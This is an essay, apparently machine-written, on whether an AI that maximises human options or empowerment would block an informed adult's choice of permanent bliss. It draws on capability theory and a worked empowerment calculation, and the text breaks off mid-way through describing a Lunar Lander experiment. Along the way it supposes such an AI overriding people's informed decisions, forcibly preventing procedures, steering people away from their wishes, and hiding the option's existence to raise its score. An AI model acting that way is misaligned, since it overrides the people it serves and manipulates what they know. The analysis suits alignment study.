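# Must an AI That Preserves People's Options Forbid Them to Choose Permanent Bliss?

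## What would an option-preserving AI protect, and what does permanent bliss give up?

An option-preserving AI has the objective of keeping or enlarging what people are able to do. Their happiness counts toward that objective only indirectly, if at all. The idea has two sources. One is the capability approach, a theory that judges human welfare by people's real opportunities. The economist Amartya Sen began to develop it in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later extended it. The other is empowerment, a measure of control that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for both artificial agents and living creatures. Researchers have so far tested option-preserving systems mostly in games and small simulated worlds. One harder question is what a far more capable system with the same objective would do about a person who wants to give up their options.

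### The problem that options were meant to solve

Suppose developers told a very powerful AI to make people happy. Because happiness depends on the state of the brain, the AI could try to produce it by acting on the brain directly. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook, calls this wireheading, which means producing pleasure by bypassing its normal causes. The word comes from the idea of running an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres, and it now also covers drugs and other methods. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments. Stimulating the brain would be a much simpler way to make each of them pleasant than improving anyone's work, friendships or health.

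*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) works out the scenario in more detail. It draws on neuroscience that treats pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, rather than as part of the sensation itself. A machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure could therefore use surgery or drugs to put the strongest possible gloss on everything people feel. Or it could put all the gloss on one experience that takes few resources to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. Giving the machine the goal of satisfying desires instead does not help much. Each person's desires conflict with one another and with other people's, so it may be easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie there than to build a world that meets the desires they have now.

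Changing an AI's instructions to prevent one bad result tends to lead to another. In an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher retells for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. The programmers then forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the goal is changed to making people happy, the AI implants electrodes in their brains and puts them in a permanent "bliss loop".

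These arguments are about what a goal would allow and don't rest on experiments, and few people who design AI defend pleasure as the sole goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a research agenda for AI that promotes human flourishing, discusses pleasure alongside the satisfaction of desires, the exercise of virtue and a list of objective goods, and argues for combining them. Still, the wireheading story did a lot to make preserving options look like an attractive alternative, so it matters exactly what goes wrong in it.

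The people in wireheading stories never asked for the electrodes, and once they have them they can no longer do anything. The stories always include both problems, so we rarely need to distinguish them. The textbook's reply to wireheading is that autonomy, the ability to shape and plan one's own life, belongs on any list of what makes a life go well, and that we should "rarely, if ever" conclude that imposing an experience on someone improves their life. This addresses the imposition, but a person who asks for the electrode will still be unable to do anything afterwards.

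### From happiness to options

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, made the case for options in a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more health, wealth, knowledge and influence. Cannell argued that an AI could therefore help people without first learning a detailed model of what they value: "It simply needs to empower us." In the comments, a reader raised the prospect of a future filled with hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce pleasure and nothing else. Cannell answered that an AI that aimed to empower people would mostly avoid such futures automatically.

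At first sight, that seems right. People on a bliss loop have no influence over anything, so an AI that scores the world by human influence would rate the loop about as low as death. The objective also produced helpful behaviour in a small experiment. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot in a small grid of cells where a locked door kept a person out of part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and its reward depended only on how many places the person could reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

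A grid of cells is much simpler than a society, so the claim should stay tentative. Bostrom (2014) remarked in *Superintelligence* that a programmer who chose freedom as the goal would run into issues similar to those that arise with happiness. One of Cannell's readers illustrated the problem by imagining a person in front of a box that scrambles their every movement into a code, which then determines the fate of the universe. By the usual measure that person has enormous control, though they could not use it to bring about anything they wanted. Preserving options may therefore still go wrong as a goal if a machine takes it too literally. But it does seem to rule out the particular outcome that made happiness look dangerous, in which a machine acting on its own initiative wires up a population for pleasure.

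### Functioning and capability

The capability approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, riding a bicycle or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Opportunities that exist only on paper do not count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* gives the example of someone in a very poor region who is free to look for work but has no food, clothing or shelter, and so has no genuine possibility of finding it.

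Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who are not eating. One is starving because there is no food. The other is fasting, for religious reasons or in protest, and could eat at any time. Their bodies may be in the same condition, so a record of functionings alone would show no difference between them. They differ in what each could do instead, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* concludes that an assessment has to include both what people achieve and what they are effectively free to achieve. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) calls it misleading to measure the quality of life by functionings only. The person fasting is also entitled to fast. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's view that people may or may not exercise a given freedom, and that "the choice is theirs".

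Someone in permanent bliss has at least one functioning, and has it to an extreme degree, because Sen's notion covers any state of a person's existence as well as deliberate action. The philosopher David Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, counts joy, boredom and fear among the examples. Pleasure is also on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, where the entry on senses, imagination and thought includes being able to have pleasurable experiences. But the person loses much of the rest of the list, including forming and revising a view of how to live, caring for other people, playing, and taking part in political life. They also lose the ability to decline the pleasure.

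This is also where the comparison with fasting fails. A person who fasts differs from one who starves because the faster can stop. Someone who chooses permanent bliss enters it freely, as the faster does, but afterwards has no alternative, like the starving person.

### Empowerment

Empowerment quantifies something similar. It measures, in bits, how many different outcomes a person's actions can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose freely between two outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits, because it takes three two-way choices to pick one out of eight. Someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0 bits.

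The number does not measure what the outcomes are worth, so permanent bliss and permanent coma both score zero. This differs greatly from the capability approach, whose users have to say which opportunities matter. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies that approach to AI and holds that remedying a person's lack of some capability counts as assistance only if it helps the person pursue projects that add to their real freedom or well-being. An AI needs a good deal of understanding to judge that. Counting outcomes requires less, which is much of the measure's appeal to engineers.

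The newest objective of this kind, proposed in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), falls somewhere between the two. It draws on Sen but keeps the arithmetic. It counts the goals a person could attain, where a goal is any condition of the world that someone might want. A person who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits. By design, the AI does not estimate which of those goals the person has. This protects people from an AI that misjudges what they want, but it also means that wanting bliss very much, and having thought about it for years, does not raise bliss's value in the calculation.

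Even under the simple count, the option of permanent bliss oddly adds to a person's total, although choosing it reduces that total to zero. If a person can reach eight outcomes and bliss is one of them, they have 3 bits, and removing bliss would leave them with slightly less.

### The standard case

A healthy, informed adult asks for a procedure that will give them permanent bliss, an artificially produced state of intense pleasure in which they will no longer act or choose. They understand that the procedure is irreversible and accept that it ends all further choice. An AI whose objective is to protect people's options can affect what happens next.

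The details of the case exclude other questions. The person is healthy, so the procedure is not an escape from illness or pain, as it would be in most debates about assisted dying. They are also informed, so explaining something to them cannot settle the matter. The case sets aside effects on other people, so any reason to intervene must concern the person's own life. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on whether pleasure is all that people want, describes a similar case, in which a machine gives its user "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which inspired such examples, is less similar because it gives its users the illusion of writing novels and making friends, whereas permanent bliss involves no illusion of doing anything.

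Permanent bliss takes away people's options mainly because it is irreversible. People already leave ordinary life for artificial pleasure from time to time, and if they do so for an evening, they give up only that evening's options. Someone who enters permanent bliss can never leave it, which makes it what mathematicians call an absorbing state. They give up everything they might have done later, including changing their mind.

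### What the AI could do

An AI could respond to a request for permanent bliss in four ways. It could prevent the procedure, for example by disabling the equipment or stopping anyone else from carrying it out. It could refuse to help but leave the person free to look elsewhere. It could permit the procedure by standing aside while others perform it. Or it could assist by performing the procedure itself. Strictly, only prevention forbids the choice, but if the AI is the only party able to perform the procedure, refusing also closes the option.

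Heitzig and Potham's objective can support either refusing permanent bliss or assisting with it. They expect their AI to refuse people the means of harming themselves unless it judges that they most probably will not do so, since later harm would reduce their power. But they also expect it to carry out an irreversible command eventually, after asking for confirmation, because a person whose order the AI never obeys was never able to attain that goal. Neither passage is about bliss, but both apply to the standard case, in which a person confirms a command that would end all their later power.

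Philosophers usually call interfering with people for their own good paternalism, and they distinguish two forms. Soft paternalists interfere only when a person's choice is uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalists are willing to interfere even when it is informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop someone from stepping onto a bridge they didn't know was unsafe, but would let them cross once they knew. The person in the standard case is informed and has asked freely, so only a hard paternalist would stop them for their own good.

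An option-preserving AI is concerned with what people can do, not with what is good for them. But people value options partly because they value choosing, and a choice is worth less if someone else can cancel it whenever it narrows the future. A person who asks for permanent bliss is using the freedom the AI exists to protect, and using it to give up all their later choices. The AI can keep their other options open only by taking away the one they picked. If it lets them go ahead, it respects their decision but leaves them with no options for it to protect.

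## Does the capability approach respect a choice to stop functioning for good?

Capability theorists typically hold that governments should secure people's capabilities and let adults decide what to do with them. This is their reply to the charge of paternalism, the complaint that listing the opportunities every human life needs amounts to telling other people how to live. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, sees "a huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health, because only the latter respects how people choose to live. A government might, for example, provide clinics and clean water but let people live unhealthily if they like. Sen leaves even more to the individual. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, explains that Sen lets people judge which functionings they have reason to value and would settle disputes about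 values through democratic debate.

The reply depends on the idea that options matter even when nobody takes them. Economists often value a set of options by the best use someone can make of it. By this measure, a diner who is certain to order the fish is no worse off if the restaurant removes every other dish from the menu. Nussbaum disagrees because "freedom has intrinsic value". The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended policies that make people take up healthy habits, and Nussbaum reports that neither she nor Sen accepts them.

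The reply also seems to protect the healthy, informed adult who asks for permanent bliss, because that person has the capabilities on Nussbaum's list and has decided what to do with them. But the examples that make the reply persuasive, such as fasting, involve people who can still change their minds.

### Three ways to give up a capability

A person can leave a capability unused, suspend it for a time, or destroy it.

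Someone who fasts leaves a capability unused, and people can leave one unused for a very long time. In *Capabilities for All?* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Begon discusses a monk who gives up sexual satisfaction for a spiritual life. Even if he keeps his vow of celibacy until he dies, he could have broken it on any earlier day, so he never lost the capability.

A patient under general anaesthetic has suspended nearly all of their capabilities, and so has someone who spends a weekend on a drug that leaves them unable to act. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed traits and skills, from combined capabilities, which are those skills together with circumstances in which the person can use them. Someone who spends a month in a sealed retreat keeps their internal capabilities but loses many combined ones until the doors open. The anaesthetised patient cannot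 use their skills at all, but will recover them on waking.

Destroying a capability means losing it with no prospect of recovery. A person who has a healthy leg amputated destroys some of their capabilities for movement. Permanent bliss destroys almost every capability on Nussbaum's list at once.

The standard reply covers the person who fasts and the monk, because they could do otherwise. It extends fairly easily to the weekend on the drug, because the person loses only a few days of choice. It doesn't cover a choice that ends all later choosing. If capabilities matter because they leave people free to choose, such a choice removes what governments should secure under that reply.

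A defender of the person's choice could answer that someone who destroys a capability is also using one. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life by it. A person who decides on permanent bliss after long thought is exercising practical reason, and anyone who stops them overrides it. But the procedure would permanently end their practical reason. Both sides can therefore appeal to the same item on the list, and the principle of protecting capabilities instead of functionings does not settle which side is right.

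The passivity of bliss does not settle the matter either. Nussbaum says that functionings need not be active, and gives "lying peacefully in the grass" as an example. Her remark that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept all through life does not directly apply to permanent bliss, because the sleepers have capabilities that they never use, whereas a person in permanent bliss has hardly any left.

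### What Nussbaum says about giving up a capability for good

Nussbaum lets governments require functioning itself in some cases. The clearest case is that a state may make children go to school because they will need what they learn there as adults. Brune notes that Nussbaum also makes an exception for people with severe mental impairments who cannot decide about their own medical treatment. Neither exception applies to an informed adult.

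Nussbaum's exceptions for adults have changed over time. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), which Begon quotes, she wrote that some capabilities are so important that governments may sometimes promote the functioning as well. She had in mind health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. She described health as valuable in itself, "independent of choice", and used this to support safety rules and laws against risky activities such as drug use.

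In the same book, Nussbaum considers adults who, apparently without coercion, want to "sign away a major capability in a permanent way". She thought interference would often be justified. Begon lists suicide, drug use, female genital cutting and selling oneself into slavery among the things Nussbaum would ban for this reason. Someone who asks for permanent bliss wants to sign away almost every major capability permanently, so in 2000 Nussbaum would very probably have supported stopping them.

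*Creating Capabilities* is more cautious. Nussbaum now names only one exception for adults, which concerns dignity. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny and lets them either pay it back in exchange for respectful treatment or keep it and suffer humiliation. She argues that a government must not offer that choice because it owes everyone respect. She adds that virtually everyone who uses the approach would prohibit slavery, even by voluntary contract. But she treats other acts that appear to destroy capabilities, such as selling an organ or taking hard drugs, as matters of "reasonable disagreement". She still rules out destroying children's capabilities, but says that for adults the approach often gives little guidance and the question can be left to the political process.

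Begon treats the restrictive passages as a fair guide to where Nussbaum's theory leads. The later book suggests that they are less central to the theory, since Nussbaum could move drug use into the area of disagreement without giving the theory up. So it is too early to conclude that her approach forbids permanent bliss. On her current view, the answer depends on whether bliss is more like taking hard drugs or more like slavery.

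Permanent bliss is closer to slavery in its effects, and in one respect it goes further, because slaves can still think, hope and sometimes escape. But slavery is incompatible with dignity in large part because one person owns and commands another, and nobody owns or humiliates the person in permanent bliss. The prohibition on slave contracts may rest on that relationship as much as on the loss of options, in which case it does not automatically apply to permanent bliss.

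Nussbaum links dignity closely to "active striving", and she excludes people in a permanent vegetative state from equal political entitlements because they have no agency of any kind. A person in permanent bliss would be conscious but would no longer strive for anything. If the exclusion extends to them, the procedure removes them from the group whose capabilities the theory protects. That looks like a strong reason to intervene beforehand, but it also means that the person has no unmet claim afterwards. Extending the exclusion to a chosen state is speculative, because Nussbaum was writing about injury and disability when she drew this line.

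### Whether the exceptions can stay exceptional

Even if Nussbaum's exceptions are few, their number may grow. *Capability Paternalism* (Claassen, 2014) examines them and derives five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. Claassen argues that some of these categories tend to expand and could lead to such widespread promotion of functionings that paternalism would no longer be an exception. How far this goes depends partly on how high the theory sets its thresholds, how long its list of capabilities is, and how it treats people who are responsible for losing their own capabilities.

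Thresholds and lists of capabilities matter most for milder forms of hedonic withdrawal. A person who spends every evening in artificial pleasure might fall short on play, friendship or political participation if the threshold is demanding and the list is long, but would probably pass if the threshold is low and the list is short. Permanent bliss puts a person below any plausible threshold for most of the capabilities on any plausible list, so the only remaining dispute in the standard case is about responsibility.

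If a society owes nothing more to adults who knowingly gave up their capabilities, it can let them choose permanent bliss. If it instead owes everyone a threshold level of capability, however they came to lose it, it has a duty to restore them to that level. It can do this for a gambler by providing a new start. But nobody can reverse the procedure that produces permanent bliss, and when a loss is irreversible, a society can meet its duty only by forcibly preventing that loss.

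Brune raises a more basic worry, about the distinction between capabilities and functionings on which the standard reply depends. People acquire and keep many capabilities by exercising them. Brune's examples include reading, swimming, riding a bicycle and maintaining social relationships. Adults who once learned to read and write quite often lose the skill after years without practice. Brune concludes that a government cannot promote capabilities of this kind without also promoting the corresponding functionings, so the distinction cannot serve Nussbaum's purpose. There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody can tell how far a person has developed a capability without seeing them use it.

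If Brune is right, leaving a capability unused can gradually destroy it. Suppose a person chooses ten years of artificial pleasure with a guaranteed return. They might come back with a healthy body but have forgotten how to do their job or keep a friend. An AI that protected capabilities would have a reason to object to this, and perhaps to regular long weekends of such pleasure, even though neither is permanent. It might also need people to demonstrate their abilities now and then so that it could check they still had them.

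The argument does not eliminate the distinction, though. Someone who fasts does not forget how to eat, and a citizen who skips an election can vote in the next one. But Nussbaum grants that people may lose internal capabilities when they have no opportunity to use them. Brune establishes that the difference is often one of degree, and that a rule against destroying capabilities would need to specify how much gradual loss counts.

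### Whose idea of a good life?

Some critics trace the paternalism to Nussbaum's list of capabilities itself. They charge her with perfectionism, the view that the state should promote a particular idea of the good life, and fear that her conception of human flourishing ends up imposed on people who do not share it. Begon cites Séverine Deneulin's *Perfectionism, Paternalism and Liberalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (2002) as an example of this objection.

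Nussbaum defends her list as serving political purposes only. She asks citizens to agree on what governments should make possible, and leaves them to disagree about how to live. This defence works well for the celibate monk, who can think that sexual satisfaction has no place in his own life and still accept that the opportunity should exist. It works less well for someone who wants permanent bliss, because they want to give up nine-tenths of the list, rather than just leave it unused, in exchange for the pleasure that appears under one heading. Insisting that they keep the rest means rejecting their view of what is worth having.

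Nussbaum's theory makes that exchange especially hard to accept. She holds that the central capabilities differ in kind, so a society cannot make up for a lack of one by supplying more of another. No amount of pleasure could therefore compensate for losing friendship or practical reason. Someone who believes it could disagrees with the theory, and is not just making an unusual choice within it. The charge of perfectionism seems right here, at least if a government relies on this part of the theory to stop that person from making the exchange.

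Sen leaves the list of capabilities to public debate, which weakens the charge but may not remove it. His approach relies on citizens reasoning together, so it has to count their capacity to do so as valuable, and permanent bliss ends that capacity too.

### Begon's capabilities to control

Begon's version of the approach is meant to avoid paternalism entirely. Nussbaum understands a capability as an opportunity to perform a valuable functioning, such as being healthy. Begon would instead define a capability as control over a domain of life, such as one's bodily health, however the person decides to use that control.

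The change matters most for people who do not value, or cannot achieve, what Nussbaum's list describes. Asexual people have no use for an opportunity for sexual satisfaction, and may find it insulting to hear that a dignified life requires one. They can still want control over their sexual lives, including the ability to avoid sexual relationships. A religious conservative and a believer in free love could agree that this control matters but disagree about how to use it. Begon argues that deaf and blind people should have the resources for "the sensory experience they want", not only treatments that would let them hear or see.

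Begon accepts that adults could use this control to harm themselves by other people's standards. Her theory would let a consenting adult have a healthy limb removed, and she counts this as an advantage. It would also let adults choose genital cutting, although she condemns the practice as it now exists, forced on young girls. These results show that her theory does not bring back the exceptions Nussbaum made, though some readers will take them as grounds for rejecting it. Begon's earlier doctoral thesis, *Policy without Paternalism* (2013), tests a strictly anti-paternalist capability theory on voluntary slavery as well as amputation.

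The treatment of amputation may not carry over to permanent bliss, because an amputee can still choose how to live. Brune describes the freedom to choose between ways of life as a second-order capacity, a competence to choose among first-order capacities such as eating, reading or cycling. Someone who has a leg removed gives up some first-order capacities but can still choose among the rest, and still controls their health, relationships and work. Someone in permanent bliss controls nothing, so they lack every capability on both Begon's list and Nussbaum's.

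Begon's text suggests that she would let people choose permanent bliss, though a defender of prevention might conclude that even she should stop them. In a note on people who choose lives without autonomy, she says that autonomy matters only as a means of pursuing one's own conception of the good, and that nobody need "maintain their autonomy over time". If a person's conception of the good is permanent bliss, their autonomy has served its purpose once they reach it. Begon acknowledges that some liberals would reject her view because they think a good life has to include autonomy.

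Her version might require assistance as well as non-interference. She wants people to have a real opportunity to do what others regard as unhealthy, and favours policies that support it. Since control over sensory experience is one of her own examples, permanent bliss could plausibly fall within a domain that a government should support. But she limits what people can demand as a matter of justice to certain central domains, so a person who turns down an operation is not entitled to the same money for a Stradivarius. She could regard permanent bliss as a similar luxury. An AI that followed her theory would have no grounds for preventing the procedure, but whether it should assist would depend on whether it classified the request as part of a central domain or as a luxury.

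### The value of freedom as such

Begon still protects specific domains. Ian Carter argues in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014) that a theory has to go further to be free of paternalism. He finds that capability theorists move between three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, each with a different degree of paternalism. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but return to functionings to avoid fetishism, which here means valuing opportunities without regard to what people get from them.

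On Carter's fourth account, freedom has value whatever its content, so people have reason to want freedom as such as well as the freedom to do particular good things. Carter thinks only this account would remove every trace of paternalism from the capability approach. In Begon's summary, it favours giving people cash to spend as they choose, as far as possible, over giving them a specific benefit such as an operation. It also gives weight to what Carter calls freedoms to dysfunction, or freedoms to act against one's own wellbeing, which would include the freedom to enter permanent bliss.

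*Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi 2025) gives a separate argument for such freedoms, based on wellbeing. Building on work by Serena Olsaretti, Intropi assumes that an activity improves a person's life only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it. People are less likely to endorse what someone has forced on them, so removing a bad option can stop a good one from improving their lives. For example, a person locked in a room with their relatives every Christmas may come to hate the gatherings, though they would have enjoyed them if they had been free to leave.

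On this view, an AI that blocks permanent bliss may reduce the value of the ordinary life it is trying to preserve. The blocked person keeps their friends and work, but may now resent them as things they cannot leave. Intropi also argues that when people choose something good over alternatives, others have more reason to believe that they endorse it. If anyone could enter permanent bliss and most people did not, this would be some evidence that they valued their lives, whereas their staying would be much weaker evidence if an AI had blocked that option.

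Intropi allows for an exception that is close to the standard case. Most people would still endorse being alive if they lost the freedom to kill themselves, so the argument gives little reason to protect that freedom. For most people, the same is probably true of the freedom to enter permanent bliss. But the exception relies on how an average person would react. Someone who has thought carefully and asked for the procedure is not average in this respect, and may well stop endorsing being alive if it is refused.

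An argument for freedom as such also seems to favour prevention. Nobody knows exactly what they will want later, so it is prudent to keep more freedom rather than less. Intropi attributes this reasoning to Carter, who uses it to explain why people benefit from having freedom in general. In the standard case, it suggests that the person should keep their options because they might come to want something else. But a person in permanent bliss will form no new plans that extra options could serve. The argument therefore supports prevention only if we compare bliss with the life the person would otherwise have led, and count the desires they would have developed in it.

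### An entitlement or a quantity

These disagreements leave open whether the capability approach protects capability as an entitlement or as a quantity to keep high over time.

Nussbaum's theory of justice fits the entitlement reading better. She holds that respect for human dignity requires a society to place each citizen above a threshold in all ten central capabilities. Her goal is to produce capabilities for each person, never using some people as a means to the capabilities of others or of the whole. The holder of an entitlement can often waive it, as a lender can forgive a loan. If capabilities work this way, a society has done its duty once it has given a person a full set of real opportunities, and an informed adult may then give them up.

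It is less certain whether people may give up all functioning, since some entitlements cannot be waived. On Nussbaum's account, citizens cannot sell their claim to respect for a penny or contract themselves into slavery. Timing may matter too. A person who fasts waives one meal at a time, whereas a person who enters permanent bliss waives everything at once, including the power to withdraw the waiver. An entitlement to *reach* the threshold would allow this, but an entitlement to stay above it for life might not, unless a person can consent today to give up claims they would otherwise have held for decades.

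On the quantity reading, a person who chooses permanent bliss has no claim to waive, because this lowers the amount of capability in the world whether or not they agreed to it. Similarly, an engineer who has to keep a reservoir above a certain level must respond when the water drops, whoever opened the sluice.

Someone can measure freedom without accepting the quantity reading. Carter treats freedom as something people can have more or less of, but, as Intropi describes the position, justice *entitles* each person to a measure of it. The two readings diverge when someone makes the amount of freedom a target and asks an agent to keep it high.

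Designers of option-preserving AI usually score people by what they can still do, so two people who can no longer do anything get the same score, even if one chose this and the other had an accident. Heitzig and Potham's AI might eventually carry out an irreversible command, but only because a person's score is higher beforehand if the AI will obey such commands. The command does not release the AI from a duty. Replacing the total score with a minimum threshold would not change this, since someone who entered permanent bliss would fall below the minimum and the AI would have the same reason to prevent it.

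By default, then, an AI objective follows the quantity reading. To follow the entitlement reading, it would need to represent who holds a claim and whether that person has validly given it up, which a measure of options leaves out. Its designers would also have to decide cases that Nussbaum can leave to the political process. She can say that her approach offers little guidance about an adult who wants to destroy their own capabilities. But an AI that receives such a request has to respond somehow, and if it does nothing while others carry out the procedure, it has permitted the procedure.

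## Would an AI that maximises people's options block the choice?

Whether an option-preserving AI blocks permanent bliss depends on how it counts options and over what period. An AI that counts only what a person can do today has a small reason to leave bliss open, since bliss is one more thing they can do. An AI that adds up what the person will be able to do on every future day has a large reason to block bliss, unless the person is very unlikely to choose it. Calculating the size of these reasons in a small worked example requires an exact definition of empowerment.

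### The formula

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took the idea of empowerment from communications engineering. A telephone line's channel capacity is the most information it can carry from one end to the other. The three researchers treat the world as such a line, with a person's actions as the input and a later state of the world as the output. The more reliably the actions determine that state, the higher the capacity.

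For a person in state *s*, the formula is

E(*s*) = max I(A; S′ | *s*)

Here A is the person's sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and S′ is the state of the world after those steps. I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the later state from knowing the actions. It equals H(S′ | *s*) − H(S′ | A, *s*), where H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

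Suppose a person has two buttons. If each button only starts a coin toss, the choice makes no difference, and their empowerment is 0 bits. If each button produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome otherwise, they have 0.53 bits. If the buttons always work, they have 1 bit. When each action has a certain outcome, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

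An option adds to a person's empowerment only if it makes a real difference to what they can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. Opening a door that is too small for the person adds nothing, and neither does opening a second door to a place they can already enter.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that the probabilities in the formula serve only to score the person's present state and do not predict what the person will do. An extra option can therefore never lower someone's empowerment today, because they could always ignore it, and today's figure stays the same however likely they are to take the option.

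### Eight ordinary options and bliss

Suppose that each day a person has eight ordinary options whose outcomes are certain, which gives them log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each morning, an AI decides whether to leave open a ninth option, permanent bliss. If the person takes it, they have 0 bits on every later day.

If an AI counts only the options a person has today, leaving bliss open scores higher, at log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Such an AI would never block bliss, even for someone who had already booked the procedure.

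Designers usually want an AI to plan ahead, so they have it maximise the sum of a person's empowerment over the future, with each day counting slightly less than the day before. With a discount factor of 0.99, tomorrow counts 99% as much as today, and the day after about 98% as much. If the AI blocks bliss, the person has 3 bits of empowerment every day, and the sum is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 bits.

If the AI leaves bliss open, the sum depends on *p*, the chance on any given day that the person takes it. Today is worth 3.17 bits. With probability 1 − *p* the person is still in ordinary life tomorrow and faces the same situation again. With probability *p* they have entered bliss, and the later days add nothing. If V is the sum, then V = 3.17 + 0.99(1 − *p*)V, which gives

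V = 3.17 / (1 − 0.99(1 − *p*))

For someone who will never choose bliss, *p* is 0 and V is 317 bits, so the AI does better by leaving bliss open. If *p* is one in a thousand, V is 288 bits, and the AI does better by blocking bliss. The two policies score the same when *p* is about 0.00057, or one day in 1,750. The AI therefore offers bliss only to people it expects to decline it. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to behave in much the same way when someone asks for the means of self-harm.

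In the standard case, the person has made up their mind, so *p* is close to 1. Leaving bliss open is then worth 3.17 bits, compared with 300 for blocking it. For the AI to let this person choose bliss, its designers would have to reduce the discount factor to about 0.054, so that tomorrow counted about a twentieth as much as today.

The same steps give a threshold for any number of ordinary options *n* and any discount factor *g*:

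*p*\* = ((1 − *g*)/*g*) × (log₂(*n* + 1)/log₂ *n* − 1)

The AI blocks bliss when the daily chance is higher than *p*\*. The table gives this threshold as one day in so many.

| Ordinary options per day | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 0.99 | *g* = 0.999 | *g* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 169 | 1,710 | 17,100 |
| 8 | 159 | 1,750 | 17,600 | 177,000 |
| 100 | 4,170 | 45,800 | 462,000 | 4.6 million |

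A more patient AI blocks more readily because it counts more of the days the person would spend in bliss. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a day one year from now counts less than 3% as much as today, so even the threshold of one day in 1,750 is for a rather short-sighted AI.

We can also read the discount factor as the chance that a person survives to the next day. An AI that discounted the future only for the risk of death would leave bliss open to someone with eight options if their chance of ever choosing it was below about 5%. For someone with a hundred options, the limit would be about 0.2%.

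The number of options matters because adding a ninth option to eight increases empowerment more than adding a hundred-and-first to a hundred. The AI is therefore strictest with people who have many options. It is more lenient with someone who has only two, and it never blocks bliss for someone who has only one, since their empowerment is already zero. This is an odd way to distribute protection, given that many people would worry most about someone who asks for bliss because life offers them little else.

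Nobody can count a person's daily options, so the exact thresholds mean little. The example also assumes that blocking does no harm, although a person might live quite differently after an AI has refused them what they most wanted. But the imbalance doesn't depend on the numbers, because one more option adds a fraction of a bit per day, while entering bliss removes every bit from then on.

### What else the AI would have reason to do

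In the example, the AI decides each morning before it sees what the person does. If it could react, it could leave bliss open until the person reached for it and then step in. Bliss would then never be a real option, and an accurate calculation would credit the person with eight outcomes instead of nine. The AI gains the extra 0.17 bits only if it is willing to let the person enter bliss.

Refusing to help would often not satisfy the objective either. Suppose the person then had to find someone else to perform the procedure, which reduced their daily chance of entering bliss from near certainty to one in a hundred. The sum would be 159 bits, still far below 300, so an AI able to prevent the procedure altogether would have reason to do so.

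The highest score, 317 bits, goes to a person who could enter bliss and never does. An AI could bring this about by making ordinary life more attractive, by talking the person out of their wish, or by making sure they never learned that the procedure existed. The formula does not distinguish between these methods, because it counts what people can reach but not what they know or believe.

Because the formula doesn't measure what outcomes are worth, it can also reward useless help. In a case from Ruiz-Serra and Heitzig's paper with Gavenčiak, a robot has three steps in which it can either let a person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing they care about, or let them reach whichever of four goals they have. The switches score 9 bits, because the person has eight choices at each step, counting the choice to do nothing. The useful help scores only 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised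 empowerment would provide the switches. The person in the worked example also has eight choices a day, and the AI would block bliss just as firmly if those choices were all useless switches.

### A hovering lander and a blocked corridor

Early experiments on assistance produced milder versions of this behaviour, in which a helper kept someone away from a goal because the person had more options elsewhere. The researchers wanted machines that could help people without having to guess their goals, and were not studying bliss.

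Guessing what a person wants can go badly wrong. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. When the robot tried to infer the person's destination from a large set of possibilities, the person reached it in only 50% of trials, because the robot sometimes put a block on top of it. When the robot maximised the person's empowerment instead, the person reached the destination every time, but took more steps on average.

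Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see where the flags were. It earned a reward for successful landings, and one version also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly took too long, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

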